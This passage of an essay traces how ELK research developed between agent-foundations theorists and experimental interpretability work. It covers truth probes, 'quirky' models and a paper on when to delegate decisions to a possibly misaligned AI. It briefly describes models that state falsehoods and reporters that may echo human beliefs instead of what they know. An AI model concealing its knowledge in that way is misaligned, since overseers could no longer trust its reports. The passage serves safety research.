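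### Two ways to get a model people can read

Alex Ray suggested seeing both kinds of research as parts of one effort. In a set of short notes headed *AGI will probably be deployed by a Moral Maze*, he plots how well people can understand a system's thinking against how far along its development is. In ordinary machine learning, people lose that understanding early, and interpretability and ELK researchers try to recover it. In Ray's view, agent-foundations researchers try to start with a system people understand and keep it understandable throughout its development.

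A commenter thought this misdescribed agent foundations. They argued that a capable system needs an enormous model of the world, down to facts such as the usual colour of tyres, and will almost certainly learn it rather than get it from people. Parts of the learned model will have no labels, and some will have no counterpart in human thought. Labelling them will require interpretability, whatever theory of agency the designers started from.

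Ray answered that a system might manage with a small model if it knew how to look things up, as in a library, and that he thought he was such a system himself. The commenter replied that Ray's own model of the world takes up about 100 trillion synapses.

The commenter has the stronger argument. Results about self-trust or about probabilities for mathematical statements concern how a reasoner should behave, and they would not show what any number in a trained network represents. Ray's picture does fit ontology identification, the part of agent foundations that ELK took up.

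### When to let someone else decide

Work on delegation has continued without reference to ELK. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, examine when a person should hand decisions to an AI whose beliefs and values are uncertain. Two of them, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, had earlier questioned whether probes can detect what a language model believes.

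They begin with a result that Levinstein and others had published in 2021. Suppose the person and the AI have the same values. Then the person should be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}(X)\geq t\big]\ \geq\ t.$$

Let $X$ be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is not. The condition then requires that if the person learned that the AI gives the diamond at least a 95% chance of being safe, they would too. They call the condition total trust.

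The condition for delegating everything is much stricter if the AI's values may differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the AI would have to share every definite preference between two actions that the person would have after learning what the AI believes and wants.

Delegating only some decisions is easier to justify. In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice expects to gain 2 by opening it, so she opens it. Before deciding, Bob learns one value that is not in the box, but he is equally likely to value the contents at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. His choices earn Alice an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If Bob had shared her values, his extra information would have earned her about 2.33. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, and reach the same conclusion. They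 add that an AI may have access to better opportunities than the person, which can make delegation worthwhile despite some difference in values.

This is robust delegation under another name, yet their paper mentions neither ELK nor MIRI's work, partly because the approaches differ. Alice decides whether to let Bob choose, and Bob never has to answer a question, whereas ELK leaves the choice with the owner and tries to extract the AI's information. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties assign probabilities to the same set of possible states, so a mismatch between their concepts does not arise.

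### People, money and references

Christiano had written papers with MIRI researchers and, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, used to lead OpenAI's alignment team. His co-author Cotra, who was not an ARC researcher, spent about 100 hours on the 2021 report, mainly to make it accessible to a broader audience. Varma and Burns ran experiments on the problem at DeepMind and OpenAI.

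Agent-foundations researchers contributed much less. The Alignment Research Center sorted the prize-winning ideas into six groups. The largest has sixteen entries, while Demski's is the only entry in its group. He took part as a contestant and critic but was not an author of any of the main experimental papers.

Shared funding is weaker evidence that ELK brought two groups together, because these funders support work they think will reduce the risks from advanced AI, whether or not it concerns ELK. Open Philanthropy had supported MIRI and consulted Christiano years before ELK. Under its newer name, Coefficient Giving, it paid for the project by Herrmann and colleagues, which has nothing to do with ELK. The Long-Term Future Fund gave a grant to Flint's group, whose paper answered ARC's request for feedback.

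Citations in the experimental papers mostly go back to ARC and no further. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* treats ELK as a form of scalable oversight, alongside debate and AI assistance for human graders. The introduction by Friedl and colleagues lists three kinds of work that followed the 2021 report: benchmarks, methods for predicting a model's beliefs, and systems designed to be honest. They omit the replies by Demski, Wentworth and Flint, although all three dealt with what counts as knowledge or as a correct translation. ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments uses MIRI's results more than any of the experimental work does.

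The detectors for the Python vault and OpenAI's tests of imitation both drew on ARC's own writing. None of the experiments on planted secrets takes its method from the 2022 replies. Any ideas that experimenters took from agent foundations seem to have reached them through the 2021 report, which had already turned ontology identification into a question about training.

The two sides also did not come to agree on what counts as success. Most experimenters would be satisfied, for the task at hand, with a probe that separated Bob's mistakes from the truth almost perfectly. Demski would still want to know what makes a reading correct, Flint would want a guarantee, and Soares would expect the probe to fail later.

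### What language models would have done anyway

Capable language models might explain much of the contact between formal and experimental work. The first label-free probes appeared a year after the ELK report, but also around the time chatbots first became widely used. Language models repeat common misconceptions and state falsehoods fluently, so researchers had practical reasons to look for what a model represents as true. Many would probably have trained probes for truth even if ARC had never written anything.

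The details of some experiments are harder to explain this way. A researcher worried only about false statements would have had little reason to build the quirky models or the Python vault, which make sense as tests of whether a reporter will repeat what somebody believes even when it is false. This suggests that ARC changed which experiments people ran on hidden knowledge. It is weaker evidence that nobody would have studied the subject otherwise, and no document records what these researchers would have done instead.

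The 2021 report's presentation may also have mattered. One commenter found the report unusually well motivated from a mainstream machine learning perspective, compared with other alignment work. A later reviewer on LessWrong also praised its presentation, but thought the wider audience underestimated how old the problem was.

Fast progress in AI may also have separated the communities. It gave machine-learning researchers models worth questioning, and it helped persuade MIRI that theoretical work would come too late. When experimenters were publishing their largest tests of hidden knowledge in 2025 and 2026, MIRI, which had first worked on ontology identification, no longer had an agent-foundations team.
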